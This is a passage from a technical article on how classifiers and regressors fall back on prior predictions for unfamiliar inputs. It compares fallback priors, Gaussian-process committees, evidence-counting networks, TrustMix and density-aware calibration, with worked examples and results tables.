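Here $p_u$ is the probability of "unknown", and the constant $\gamma$ controls how much the loss concentrates on difficult images. The target $t$ starts at 1 and then follows a running average of the model's own probability for the correct class. If the model gives a wrong class a probability of 0.3 and "unknown" 0.1, then $\beta$ is 0.2, and the loss raises $p_u$. Once $p_u$ exceeds the probability of every wrong class, $\beta$ is zero and the loss no longer raises $p_u$ in this way. This trains the network to assign probability to "unknown" instead of to a wrong class when it is uncertain.

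This improves calibration on several ordinary test sets. With one network on CIFAR-100, the ECE was 3.5%, compared with 7.5% for focal loss (a standard alternative) and 12.2% for an earlier method with an unknown class. On house numbers, the ECE was 2.5%, worse than the earlier method's 0.6%.

The training affects the class probabilities directly, so this "unknown" does more than rank inputs. However, it measures difficulty, because its probability rises on familiar images that the model gets wrong, and this makes it a poor $w_0$. Suppose a familiar but blurred photograph could equally well be a cat or a dog, and the expert gives each a probability of 0.5. If "unknown" takes a weight of 0.4 and the fallback prior is even over ten classes, the probability of the correct animal falls to 0.34, and the NLL rises from 0.69 to 1.08.

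## Which prior should the model fall back on?

When $w_0$ is close to one, the fallback prior determines the prediction. Ordinary training data contain no answers for unfamiliar inputs, so choosing a prior means assuming something about those answers.

| Fallback prior | Assumption about unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|
| Uniform over classes | Nothing makes one class likelier than another |
| Training class frequencies | The classes are as common as they were in training |
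| Broad Gaussian (regression) | The answers lie within a few standard deviations of a chosen mean |
| Average over a prior on expert parameters | The new type resembles a random draw from the types the prior allows |
| Outside forecast or domain model | The outside source stays reliable where the model doesn't |

### Where the candidates come from

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, trained a classifier to output a flat Dirichlet distribution on unfamiliar images. A Dirichlet is a distribution over lists of class probabilities, and in the flat one every list is equally plausible. They justify this choice by the principle of insufficient reason, under which possibilities should be treated alike when nothing favours any of them. The average probability of each of $K$ classes across the lists is $1/K$, so for a single prediction the flat Dirichlet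 is equivalent to the uniform prior. The two differ only if labels arrive later. After one confirmed case of pneumonia from a new make of scanner, the flat Dirichlet over three diagnoses raises the probability of pneumonia from 1/3 to 1/2, while a fixed uniform prior keeps it at 1/3.

Training frequencies are easy to compute, but they may only reflect how someone assembled the dataset. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of each class, so its frequency prior is uniform. A medical dataset may contain extra tumour cases so that the network trains on enough of them, in which case a hospital's own records would give better base rates.

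The fourth option is what an expert would predict before it had any data, averaged over the parameter values it might have. The new-cluster term of a Dirichlet process mixture uses this prediction, which is easy to interpret when each expert is a straight line but much harder when it is a deep network. Malinin and Gales note that with tens of millions of parameters, it is difficult to choose a prior that makes the predictions spread out on unfamiliar inputs. *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty* (2018) describes the same difficulty and puts the prior on the outputs instead. The method adds noise to training inputs and trains the network to give a broad distribution for these noisy inputs, with a mean that the designer chooses. It assumes that uncertainty learned at the edge of the data will extend to all inputs farther away.

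An outside source can depend on the input, so it keeps some information that a fixed prior discards. For example, a hospital could use disease rates by age. But a badly chosen fallback can do harm, as Ziomek and colleagues found in a test described in the next section.

### What a wrong prior costs

Suppose 90% of the training X-rays show healthy patients, 9% show pneumonia and 1% show a tumour. The table gives the average NLL of three priors in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

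| Fallback prior | Frequencies still hold | Classes equally common | Every patient has a tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Training frequencies | 0.36 | 2.37 | 4.61 |
| Average of the two | 0.59 | 1.27 | 1.76 |

One argument for the uniform prior is that it has the lowest worst-case loss. Its loss is $\log 3 = 1.10$ whichever classes the unfamiliar inputs belong to. Any other prior gives at least one class a probability below 1/3, so its loss exceeds 1.10 if all the unfamiliar inputs belong to that class.

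The usual reply is that this worst case is far-fetched and that base rates are often informative. A new make of scanner, for example, would not mean that every patient has a tumour. In this example, the frequency prior beats the uniform one until the true frequencies have moved about 37% of the way from their training values to equality, when tumours would be thirteen times as common as in training. Base rates can also help in forecasting. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *Competence-Gated Pooling of Language Models and Priors for Event Forecasting*, collected 2,357 yes-or-no questions, of which 18.5% turned out "yes". They score forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"), so lower is better. Always forecasting 18.5% would score 0.151, compared with 0.250 for always forecasting 50%.

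The uniform prior also depends on how the designer lists the classes. Splitting pneumonia into bacterial and viral lowers the probability of "healthy" from 1/3 to 1/4, although nothing about the patients has changed.

However, base rates can be wrong for unfamiliar inputs in particular. If rare diseases make X-rays look strange, they will be more common among the inputs that trigger the fallback than in the training set. Averaging the two priors is a reasonable hedge when nobody knows whether the base rates hold for these inputs. The average gives every class at least half the probability that either prior gives it, so its log loss is never more than $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats above that of the better prior.

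### Choosing a Gaussian for regression

The worst-case argument doesn't carry over directly to regression, because no uniform distribution covers an unlimited range of numbers. A designer who uses a Gaussian has to choose its width, and the trade-off resembles the one between a prior based on frequencies and a uniform one.

By default, Ziomek and colleagues assume that the overall mean and variance of the predictions stay the same everywhere. Their fallback is a Gaussian with the mean and variance of the trained model's predictions over the training inputs. For classification, they do the same with each class score and then convert the scores to probabilities. Because the variance comes from the predictions, it leaves out the noise in the answers. If a well-fitted model explains only a fifth of the variance in the answers, the fallback has about a fifth of the right variance. With answers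 scaled to a variance of 1, its average NLL is 2.6 even if nothing has shifted, compared with 1.4 for a Gaussian with the right variance.

Charpentier and colleagues instead use a prior with a mean of 0 and a variance of 100 on rescaled answers. If the rescaling gives the training answers a variance of 1, the prior's standard deviation is ten times theirs. When the answers haven't shifted, its average log loss is 1.8 nats higher than that of a Gaussian matched to the training answers. The wide prior does better once the average answer has moved by more than about 1.9 standard deviations of the training answers. After a shift of five standard deviations, its average log loss is 3.4 nats, compared with 13.9 for the matched Gaussian.

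### Gaussian processes return to their prior by themselves

Some models reach a prior without a separate type for unfamiliar inputs. A Gaussian process begins with a prior over functions, and the observations then pull its prediction away from the prior. At an input $x$, the predicted mean and variance of the function are

$$\mu(x) = m + \mathbf{k}^{\top}(\mathbf{K}+\sigma^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-m), \qquad v(x) = s^2 - \mathbf{k}^{\top}(\mathbf{K}+\sigma^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}$$

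Here $m$ and $s^2$ are the prior mean and variance, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, and $\mathbf{y}$ holds the observed answers. The matrix $\mathbf{K}$ holds the prior covariances between the function's values at the training inputs, and $\mathbf{k}$ holds the prior covariances between those values and the function's value at $x$. With the usual choices of covariance, $\mathbf{k}$ approaches zero as $x$ moves away from the data, so the predicted mean and variance approach $m$ and $s^2$.

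Take the prior from the earlier regression example, with mean 4 and variance 9, and a single observation of 10 with noise variance 1. Let the covariance fall with distance $r$ as $9e^{-r^2/2}$.

| Distance from the observation | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 8.9 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 9.0 |

The Gaussian process's variance rises steadily to the prior's 9 and never exceeds it. Where the mean is halfway between 10 and 4, the variance is 6.5, whereas the mixture of an expert at 10 and the same prior had a variance of 14 at its halfway point. The two differ because the Gaussian process treats the prior and the observation as information about one function, so an observation can only reduce the uncertainty. The mixture treats the expert and the prior as competing answers, so the distance between them adds to the uncertainty.

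The unit of distance in this example, called the length scale, determines how far an input can be from familiar data before the prediction returns to the prior. Training usually estimates the length scale from familiar data, so it reflects how quickly the answers vary there. The designer still has to assume that the function behaves similarly elsewhere.

### Committees can lose the prior

Exact Gaussian processes become impractical beyond about 10,000 training points, because the computation grows with the cube of the number of points. *Distributed Gaussian Processes* (Deisenroth and Ng, 2015) compares ways of splitting the data among many Gaussian process experts and combining their predictions. These experts can hold random subsets of the data, so they don't specialize in different types of data.

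The simplest rule multiplies the experts' Gaussians. Their precisions (one divided by the variance) then add, which makes the combined variance too small away from the data. If each of $M$ experts has returned to the prior variance $s^2$, the product has variance $s^2/M$, so combining a hundred experts with no data nearby gives a prediction a hundred times as precise as that of one.

The Bayesian committee machine, which Tresp introduced in 2000, corrects this by dividing out the extra copies of the prior. Each expert's prediction already includes the prior once, so multiplying $M$ predictions includes it $M$ times. Dividing by the prior $M-1$ times leaves one copy, which is what Bayes' rule requires if the experts' datasets are independent given the function value at $x$. Deisenroth and Ng's robust version also gives each expert a weight $\beta_k$:

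$$\frac{1}{v(x)} = \sum_{k=1}^{M}\frac{\beta_k}{v_k(x)} + \Bigl(1-\sum_{k=1}^{M}\beta_k\Bigr)\frac{1}{s^2}, \qquad \beta_k = \tfrac12\bigl(\log s^2 - \log v_k(x)\bigr)$$

The weight measures how much the expert's data have reduced its uncertainty at $x$, an idea from Cao and Fleet's *Generalized Product of Experts for Automatic and Principled Fusion* (2014). An expert with no relevant data gets a weight of zero, and if all the weights are zero, the model's prediction is the prior. The table applies the rules to four experts with a prior variance of 9. An expert has a variance of 1 if it has relevant data and 9 if it doesn't.

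| Combined variance | All four have data | One has data | None has data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Product with weights of 1/4 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Product with weights $\beta_k$ | 0.23 | 0.91 | Infinite |
| Bayesian committee machine | 0.27 | 1.00 | 9.00 |
| Robust committee machine | 0.25 | 0.92 | 9.00 |

The infinite variance arises because every $\beta_k$ falls to zero and nothing replaces the lost precision, as *Generalized Robust Bayesian Committee Machine for Large-scale Gaussian Process Regression* (2018) points out. A product with equal weights returns to the prior, but its predictions are too cautious near the data because combining four informed experts gives no more confidence than using one.

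A model that returns to the right variance can still predict poorly. Deisenroth and Ng trained 4,096 experts on 700,000 flights and predicted the delays of the next 100,000. The average NLL was 14.1 for the plain product and 14.7 for the Bayesian committee machine, whose predictions suffered from experts with too little data. The robust version reached 9.1, and the equally weighted product did best at 8.1. The robust version was slightly ahead of the equally weighted product with two million training flights (8.4 against 8.6) and slightly behind with five million (8.8 against 8.7). Most test flights probably resembled the training flights, so these results mainly test how the committees weight their experts.

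*Information-Based Calibration of Uncertainty Quantification in Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models* (Ong, Barucca and colleagues, 2026) notes that both committee machines require every expert to share one prior and one set of settings, which makes local patterns harder to fit. It instead uses weighted products, whose experts can differ, and shrinks their excess variance with a correction based on how much information each expert's data provide. Across four artificial functions and six datasets, this lowered the NLL by 2.3% and a measure of calibration error by 12.0% on average.

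All the rules in the table treat the experts as independent. *Aggregation Models with Optimal Weights for Distributed Gaussian Processes* (2024) warns that this makes the rules' predictions inconsistent as the dataset grows. A gated mixture avoids adding up precisions. In a six-expert example from *When Gaussian Process Meets Big Data* (2018), the plain product was overconfident and had a poor mean, while a gated mixture predicted well.

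### Counting evidence

Charpentier and colleagues' Natural Posterior Network applies the same idea of updating a prior to a deep network. The ensemble version appeared earlier, as the closest tested relative of a mixture with type 0. A single network uses

$$\chi_{\text{post}}(x) = \frac{n_0\,\chi_0 + n(x)\,\chi(x)}{n_0 + n(x)}, \qquad n(x) = B\,q(\phi(x))$$

As in the ensemble, the formula weights the network's prediction $\chi(x)$ and the prior's $\chi_0$ by their evidence, $n(x)$ and $n_0$. A normalising flow estimates the density $q$ of the features $\phi(x)$, and the constant $B$ converts this density into the count $n(x)$. Because a density integrates to one, raising it on the training data lowers it elsewhere, so the evidence can be low for unfamiliar inputs without training on examples of them.

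The odds of the prior against the network are $n_0/(B\,q(\phi(x)))$, which equal the odds of type 0 if type 0 has a flat density over the features. The ratio $n_0/B$ therefore combines the type prior and the density $q_0$ in one number, which the designer has to choose. Charpentier and colleagues found that increasing $B$ with the number of features helped. A flat density did badly in the 512-dimensional CIFAR-100 features discussed earlier, but Charpentier and colleagues' networks use far fewer features, which should reduce the problem.

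Suppose the network and the prior have equal evidence. If the network gives three diagnoses probabilities of (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and the prior is uniform, the result is (0.617, 0.207, 0.177), the same as a two-part mixture gives at $w_0 = 0.5$. The network also keeps the total count, which the mixture lacks. A total of 6 means the probabilities themselves are very uncertain, while a total of 600 would mean they are well established.

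For regression, $\chi$ holds the averages of $y$ and $y^2$. If the expert has mean 10 and variance 1, its averages are 10 and 101. If the prior has mean 4 and variance 9, its averages are 4 and 25. Equal evidence gives 7 and 63, so the variance is $63 - 7^2 = 14$, the same as the mixture's. The network's final prediction has a single peak, with heavier tails than a Gaussian because it accounts for the limited evidence.

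The evidence can stay high on an unfamiliar input because training tends to discard features that the task doesn't need. In Charpentier and colleagues' example, a network that classifies shapes would probably miss a change of colour, which may be harmless if colour really is irrelevant to the answer.

On familiar robot-arm data, the single network had a calibration error of 2.0, lower than that of either ensemble compared earlier. On concrete strength, its error was 5.4, about the same as that of the ensemble of Natural Posterior Networks and higher than the ordinary ensemble's.

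### A gated version with almost no prior

Mohammed, Daneshfar and Liò (2026), in *GEM-FI*, combine several evidence-counting heads with a learned router, which looks very close to a mixture of experts with a fallback. Each head $k$ turns its class scores $u_c$ into counts

$$\alpha_c = \rho(x)\,e^{u_c} + 10^{-8}$$

where $\rho(x)$ is a density score that falls on unfamiliar inputs. Dividing the counts by their sum gives the head's class probabilities. The router averages the heads, and a gate then multiplies each class probability by a number between 0.1 and 0.9 before the model rescales them.

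The prior enters this formula only through the $10^{-8}$, which is too small to matter until the density is nearly zero. Suppose a head has scores of 5, 0 and 0, which give the top class a probability of 0.987. If $\rho$ falls from 1 to 0.001, all three counts shrink by the same factor and the probability stays at 0.987. With a prior count of 1 per class, it would drop to 0.36. With $10^{-8}$, $\rho$ has to fall to about one ten-billionth before the probability drops to 0.55. Densities over hundreds of features can get that small, but the probability is then likely to change abruptly.

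The gate can't supply the missing prior either. If it shrinks every class by the same factor, the rescaling cancels its effect. Even at its extremes, 0.1 for the top class and 0.9 for the others, it lowers a top-class probability of 0.987 only to 0.89. Training adds a penalty that pulls the counts towards a flat Dirichlet, and it includes artificial outliers on which the model learns to be uncertain. The model's caution on unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on how well that training generalises, and Mohammed and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that confidence falls as support from the data falls.

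The reported results on CIFAR-10 are strong, with 93.75% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.068, compared with 91.11% and 0.143 for an earlier density-based method. With more than two classes, the Brier score for each input sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the true outcome over all classes. The calibration figures need checking, however, because a simpler version in the same comparison is listed with a Brier score of 0.0127 and 93.34% accuracy, which is arithmetically impossible. Each wrong answer scores at least 0.5, since the true class can't have more probability than the class the model chose, so an error rate of 6.66% implies an average score of at least 0.033.

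### Using an outside forecast as the prior

Tiwari and colleagues study a case in which the fallback is another forecaster. Their questions come from prediction markets, forecasting communities and public data series. For each question, the system has an outside probability $g$ and forecasts from five language models. The data series have no outside forecasts, so for those questions $g$ is the share of "yes" answers among training questions from the same source.

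With one language model whose forecast is $f$, the pooled forecast is $g + \lambda(f-g)$, and for an outcome $y$ the weight with the lowest expected Brier score is

$$\lambda^{*} = -\frac{\mathbb{E}[(f-g)(g-y)]}{\mathbb{E}[(f-g)^2]}$$

The model should get some weight when its disagreements with the outside forecast tend to correct that forecast's errors. Suppose the market gives 30% on a group of questions, the model gives 50%, and 35% turn out "yes". The model is off by 15 points and the market by only 5, but the best weight for the model is still 0.25, which brings the pooled forecast to 35%.

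Their gate uses questions with known answers to estimate separate weights for each source of questions. It shrinks the weights of sources with little data towards a common set, then recalibrates the result. Across all 2,357 questions, this improved the Brier score from 0.0771 for the outside forecasts to 0.0732 (p = 0.001), while one common set of weights reached only 0.0759. According to a later version of the paper, the benefit of separate weights is smaller and less firmly established than the overall gain from adding language models.

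On a subset of 1,294 questions with real market prices, the gate gave no significant improvement (p = 0.42) and assigned the models little weight. A model can add less when the fallback is already good. The models tested were Gemini 2.5 Flash and four Qwen models with at most 32 billion parameters. All were well behind the strongest models of late 2026 and had no web search, so a current system might add more.

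The four Qwen models' stated confidence did not help in deciding when to trust them. Tiwari and colleagues tested whether it predicted which questions a model would forecast better than the outside source. The AUROC ranged from 39% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

The gate also differs from type 0 in how it handles a new source. A source with no resolved questions gets the common weights, so the language models keep the influence they have gained elsewhere. Tiwari and colleagues recommend that a cautious system start close to the outside forecast instead and give the models more weight only as evidence accumulates.

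## Can a fallback be added to a model that is already trained?

Ziomek and colleagues designed TrustMix to add a fallback prior to a trained model without changing the model's parameters. It fits a small gate that moves the prediction towards the prior as inputs become less familiar. The trained model is the only expert in the mixture formula, and its mixture weight is the trust, $T(x) = 1-w_0(x)$. The experiments therefore test falling back on a prior but not routing among several experts.

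### Turning distance into trust

The gate uses only a deviation signal $D(x)$, the squared Mahalanobis distance between the input's features and the mean of all the training features. In deeper networks, TrustMix averages this distance over several layers, such as the four main stages of a ResNet-152. On ImageNet and a large set of Amazon reviews, 1% of the training data was enough to estimate the means and covariances.

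A single Gaussian describes data with several types only crudely. Suppose one feature has equally large clusters at −5 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The overall mean is 0, so an input at 0 has $D = 0$, the most familiar value possible, even though it lies five standard deviations from the center of either cluster. A version with several experts would probably need a separate distance for each type.

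The gate converts $D$ into trust with a sigmoid:

$$T(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,g(D(x))}}$$

Here $g$ is a network with two hidden layers of 16 units, and $g(D)$ is the log-odds of type 0. If familiar features followed one Gaussian and type 0 had a flat density, Bayes' rule would make $g(D)$ equal to $D/2$ plus a constant. That rule is far too abrupt with hundreds of features, so TrustMix learns the slope instead. With a slope of 0.02, an increase in $D$ from 512 to 564 would multiply the odds by 2.8 instead of $e^{26}$.

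Ziomek and colleagues prove that trust, $T$, never rises with $D$ and tends to zero as $D$ grows without limit. The proof relies on all the weights in $g$ being positive and on its activation function never decreasing and having no upper limit. A larger $D$ raises the input to every unit in the first layer, so the outputs of those units never fall. Because the weights are positive, the inputs to the next layer never fall either. The same holds for each later layer, so $g$ never falls as $D$ rises. If $D$ grows without limit, so does the output of every unit, and $g$ therefore tends to infinity and $T$ to zero.

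The proof holds for any values of the fitted parameters, so a bad fit cannot reverse the relationship between $D$ and trust. But it does not establish how quickly trust falls or that an unfamiliar input has a large $D$. A final layer norm, for example, limits the size of the features and therefore how large $D$ can be. Ziomek and colleagues had earlier recommended layer norms to keep predictions bounded.

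### Learning when to distrust from familiar data

TrustMix fits the gate's parameters and a few corrections to the base model's scale by minimising the NLL on an ordinary validation set. As described earlier, a gate that received the whole input could learn to fall back on the prior for difficult familiar examples. This gate receives only $D$, so it must trust all inputs with the same $D$ equally, and it cannot trust an input more when $D$ is larger.

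The method therefore needs validation inputs that differ in $D$ and a model whose errors tend to grow with $D$. To test the first requirement, Ziomek and colleagues removed part of the validation set for ImageNet and for a task that predicts a ship's engine power. Removing the points with the largest $D$ typically hurt performance under shift much more than removing the same number at random. A team that removes outliers from its validation data could thus discard the examples the gate needs most.

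To test the second, they measured the rank correlation between $D$ and the base model's NLL on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. It was 0.49 for predicting age from faces and between 0.32 and 0.40 for three image classifiers, but only 0.22 for weather, 0.09 for a test on Yelp reviews and 0.08 for ship power. All the correlations were positive and statistically significant, but where they were weakest, $D$ gives the gate little information about the base model's NLL.

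The choice of signal can matter too. Ziomek and colleagues replaced $D$ with an energy score, which is low when the class scores are high. On ImageNet, this made little difference for a vision transformer (ViT), but it raised a ResNet-152's ECE on corrupted images from 0.069 to 0.103.

### Regression: what the fallback adds

In regression, TrustMix first multiplies the base model's standard deviation by a fitted constant. It then mixes in the fallback, by default a Gaussian matched to the model's training predictions, and reduces the mixture to a single Gaussian.

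The main competitors are variance scaling and dropout, which Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging*, combined. With dropout switching off random units at prediction time, repeated runs give different answers, and their spread estimates the model's ignorance. Variance scaling multiplies every predicted standard deviation by

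$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\hat\sigma_i^2}}$$

where the sum runs over $m$ validation examples. If the typical error is 1.5 predicted standard deviations, $s$ is 1.5. Laves and colleagues found that medical-image networks underestimated their uncertainty because they had fitted the training answers too closely, and that this one number largely corrected it. A more flexible correction, a small neural network, tended to overfit the validation data.

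Ziomek and colleagues also built a distance-aware version, which multiplies the standard deviation by $A + B\,D(x)$, where $A$ and $B$ are fitted constants. It uses the same signal as TrustMix but has no fallback, so comparing the two helps separate the benefit of the signal from the benefit of the prior.

#### An artificial test with a known prior

The artificial test used random functions of ten inputs, drawn from a Gaussian process. Each model trained on 1,000 points whose inputs all lay between −1 and 1, with 200 more for validation. The 2,000 test points had inputs between −2 and 2. If these points were spread evenly, only about one in a thousand had all ten inputs within the training range. In one version, the function varied equally everywhere, so the default fallback was right. In the other, the function varied less at points far from the origin, so the default was too wide. The table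 gives the median NLL over ten runs.

| Method | Default right | Default too wide |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 18.99 | 11.29 |
| Variance scaling | 12.07 | 11.94 |
| Dropout | 2.22 | 1.34 |
| Distance-aware scaling | 2.18 | 1.72 |
| TrustMix, default fallback | 1.44 | 0.71 |
| TrustMix, true prior | 1.41 | 0.66 |
| Exact Gaussian process | 1.39 | 0.64 |

These results show how much confident extrapolation can hurt performance, but they are a weak test of the gate. There was almost nothing to learn about the test points, so the best strategy was to predict the prior for all of them. Predicting the true prior every time, with no training, would score about 1.42 in the first version and 0.66 in the second.

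The wrong default made predictions only 0.05 nats worse, probably because it wasn't very wrong. The function's variance was about 0.36 at a typical training point and 0.22 at a typical test point. A fallback centred on the wrong value could do far more harm.

#### Real data

The age task used a ResNet-18 and corrupted photographs from the UTK-Face dataset. The weather task's test data came from new stations and periods, and the ship-power task's came from simulations of unusual operating conditions. DistilBERT, a language model, learned to predict the scores of Amazon reviews and was then tested on reviews from three other sites. The table gives the median NLL under shift, which can be negative because a probability density can exceed 1.

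| Task | Base model | Dropout and variance scaling | Distance-aware scaling | TrustMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted faces | 8.36 | 7.29 | 2.12 | 1.57 |
| Weather | 1.64 | 0.26 | 2.25 | 0.24 |
| Ship power | −0.28 | −0.36 | −0.28 | −0.44 |
| Google Play reviews | 1.54 | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| TripAdvisor reviews | 1.57 | 1.40 | 1.36 | 1.35 |
| Yelp reviews | 1.72 | 1.47 | 1.50 | 1.47 |

TrustMix was best or tied on every task, and it matched or beat the others on familiar data. But on the reviews, it barely improved on distance-aware scaling, so the fallback itself added very little. On the faces, distance-aware scaling achieved about nine-tenths of the total reduction in NLL.

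The fallback's contribution is clearer in the prediction intervals for the faces. Intervals meant to contain 95% of the true ages contained 60% with the base model, 85% with distance-aware scaling and 83% with TrustMix. The average interval was almost seven times as wide with distance-aware scaling as with TrustMix (18.6 against 2.7, in the units of the rescaled ages). Distance-aware scaling keeps the model's mean even when it is far from the true age, so it can only cover that age by widening the interval. TrustMix also moves the mean back towards a typical age.

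*Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that is designed to add uncertainty to a trained network without changing its point predictions. It replaces the network's activation functions with Gaussian processes that have the same average output. If the original network extrapolates to an age of 140, the modified network still predicts 140, but with less confidence.

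On the weather data, calibrating on familiar inputs made the uncertainty estimates worse under shift. The base model's 95% intervals contained 97% of familiar answers, so variance scaling narrowed them. Under shift, the intervals were already too narrow before scaling, and narrowing them further raised the NLL from 1.64 to 2.25. Distance-aware scaling gave practically the same results, so the fitted scaling apparently depended little on $D$.

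TrustMix had a much lower NLL on the weather data, but its intervals contained only 85% of the shifted answers, compared with 89% for the base model and 93% for dropout with variance scaling. On ship power, coverage was 91%, 93% and 97%, respectively. TrustMix's weather intervals did not widen under shift, with an average width of 0.72 on familiar data and 0.71 on shifted data. Its lower NLL on weather may come from avoiding a few extreme errors rather than from more cautious predictions overall. Ziomek and colleagues treat coverage as secondary because they fitted every method to the NLL.

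#### Choosing the next experiment

Bayesian optimisation, which Zhang and colleagues used to search for molecules, chooses the next input using a model of the results so far. Because the search often considers inputs far from earlier ones, overconfident extrapolation can send it to the wrong places. Ziomek and colleagues ran searches on seven standard test functions, 25 times each, with either two input variables and 20 starting points or ten input variables and 5,000 starting points.

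TrustMix had a better average rank than the other neural methods early in the searches and largely kept its lead. It closely matched a full Gaussian process on the small problems. On the large problems, where a full Gaussian process would have been too slow, it outranked an approximate one. Average ranks don't show how much the final results differed.

### Classification: mixing scores instead of probabilities

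For classification, TrustMix mixes the class scores (logits) and treats them as uncertain. It first rescales the base model's scores, giving $f_c$ for class $c$. The fallback is a Gaussian for each class, with the mean $\mu_{0c}$ and variance $\sigma_{0c}^2$ of that class's score over the training inputs. The mixed score has mean and variance

$$\mu_c = T f_c + (1-T)\mu_{0c}, \qquad \sigma_c^2 = T\sigma_f^2 + (1-T)\sigma_{0c}^2 + T(1-T)(f_c-\mu_{0c})^2$$

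where $\sigma_f^2$ is a fitted constant. TrustMix then divides each mean by $\sqrt{1+\pi^2\sigma_c^2/8}$ and applies the softmax, so an uncertain score counts for less.

Suppose a classifier has three equally common classes and normally gives the right class a score of 6 and the others a score of 0. Each class's score then has a mean of 2 and a variance of 8 over the training set. The table shows the probability of the top class when $\sigma_f^2$ is zero and the scores are 6, 0 and 0.

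| Trust | Average the probabilities | Average the scores only | TrustMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Simply averaging the scores leaves the model overconfident, as in the earlier section on computing predictions. The variance correction more than offsets this overconfidence, because an extreme score is far from the fallback's mean, which increases the variance and limits the score's influence.

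With many classes, the correction is much stronger. Suppose there are 1,000 classes, the fallback's mean scores are all zero, and every class but one scores zero. The remaining class cannot reach a probability of 0.5 unless trust is above 0.98, however high its score. If the model averaged probabilities, trust of about 0.5 would be enough. So trust in TrustMix's classifier controls how sharp the prediction is and isn't the probability that the expert applies.

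The correction is also only an approximate average over the uncertain scores. TrustMix takes it from *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig, 2025), which derives a similar formula with the constant $\pi/8$. That paper also replaces the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class and rescales the results to sum to one. TrustMix keeps the softmax and uses $\pi^2/8$, which is about three times as large. With $\pi/8$, the 0.54 in the table would be 0.67. Fitting on validation data can compensate for some of this difference.

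### Raising the temperature where data are sparse

Temperature scaling uses one divisor, fitted on validation data, for every input. Density-aware calibration, which Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, introduced, lets that number depend on the input:

$$S(x) = w_0 + \sum_{l} w_l\,s_l(x)$$

For each chosen layer $l$, $s_l$ is the distance from the input's features to their $k$-th nearest neighbour in the training set, with $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10. The layer weights, which are unrelated to the weights of a mixture, must be positive, so the temperature rises where training data are sparse. With scores of 6, 0 and 0, the top class has a probability of 0.995 at a temperature of 1, 0.79 at 3 and 0.48 at 10.

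This is in effect an incomplete fallback on the uniform prior. Tomani and colleagues normalise the features, and two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so the temperature is limited. Confidence can therefore still approach 1 if the class scores keep growing. The method also never changes which class ranks first, so it cannot return to base rates as TrustMix can.

Tomani and colleagues tested the method on clean images and five levels of corruption. Adding it to temperature scaling reduced the average ECE from 0.115 to 0.065 for one CIFAR-100 network and from 0.045 to 0.035 for a ResNet-152 on ImageNet. It made almost no difference for another CIFAR-100 network, and combining it with a more flexible calibration method on that network raised the ECE from 0.110 to 0.150.

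Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, found that density-aware calibration had mixed effects on real shifts, such as new scanners and hospitals. It helped considerably on mammograms, had little effect on several datasets and made some calibrators worse on tissue slides. For single models, the simpler method of adding unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration data, about a tenth as many as the ordinary images, worked best. It improved calibration under shift but often made it somewhat worse on familiar images.

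*Query2Uncertainty* (2026) extends density-aware scaling to 3D object detection and also adjusts the predicted variances of the boxes. Its method is similar to the distance-aware scaling in the regression tests, and it too has no fallback prior.

### Results on corrupted images

Ziomek and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For the shifted test images, they used the heaviest of five levels of corruption. Every method used only familiar validation images. The table lists ECE, then NLL, on the corrupted images, averaged over three runs.

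| Dataset and network | Base model | Temperature scaling | Density-aware | TrustMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.253 / 1.86 | 0.181 / 1.56 | 0.171 / 1.54 | 0.164 / 1.58 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 0.332 / 4.19 | 0.185 / 3.44 | 0.164 / 3.36 | 0.173 / 3.48 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.288 / 3.61 | 0.225 / 3.36 | 0.273 / 3.47 | 0.192 / 3.45 |
| ImageNet, ViT | 0.028 / 3.25 | 0.101 / 3.27 | 0.074 / 3.24 | 0.021 / 3.28 |
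| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 0.040 / 3.49 | 0.183 / 3.61 | 0.132 / 3.51 | 0.069 / 3.67 |

TrustMix had a lower ECE than temperature scaling in all five cases. Its NLL was slightly higher, but most of the differences in NLL were within the margin of error. ECE uses only the confidence in the top class, while NLL depends on the probability of the true class, which is often not the top one on a badly corrupted image. TrustMix therefore seems to be better at lowering confidence than at distributing the remaining probability.

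The paper reports that TrustMix had the lowest ECE under shift, or tied for it, in every setting. Its figures for the ResNet-152 contradict this, since the unmodified model did better on corrupted images by both measures. This is probably because the ImageNet models were underconfident on familiar images. Temperature scaling sharpened their predictions, which improved calibration on familiar images but worsened it on corrupted ones. TrustMix undid most of that harm, and it reduced the ResNet's ECE on familiar images from 0.132 to 0.017.

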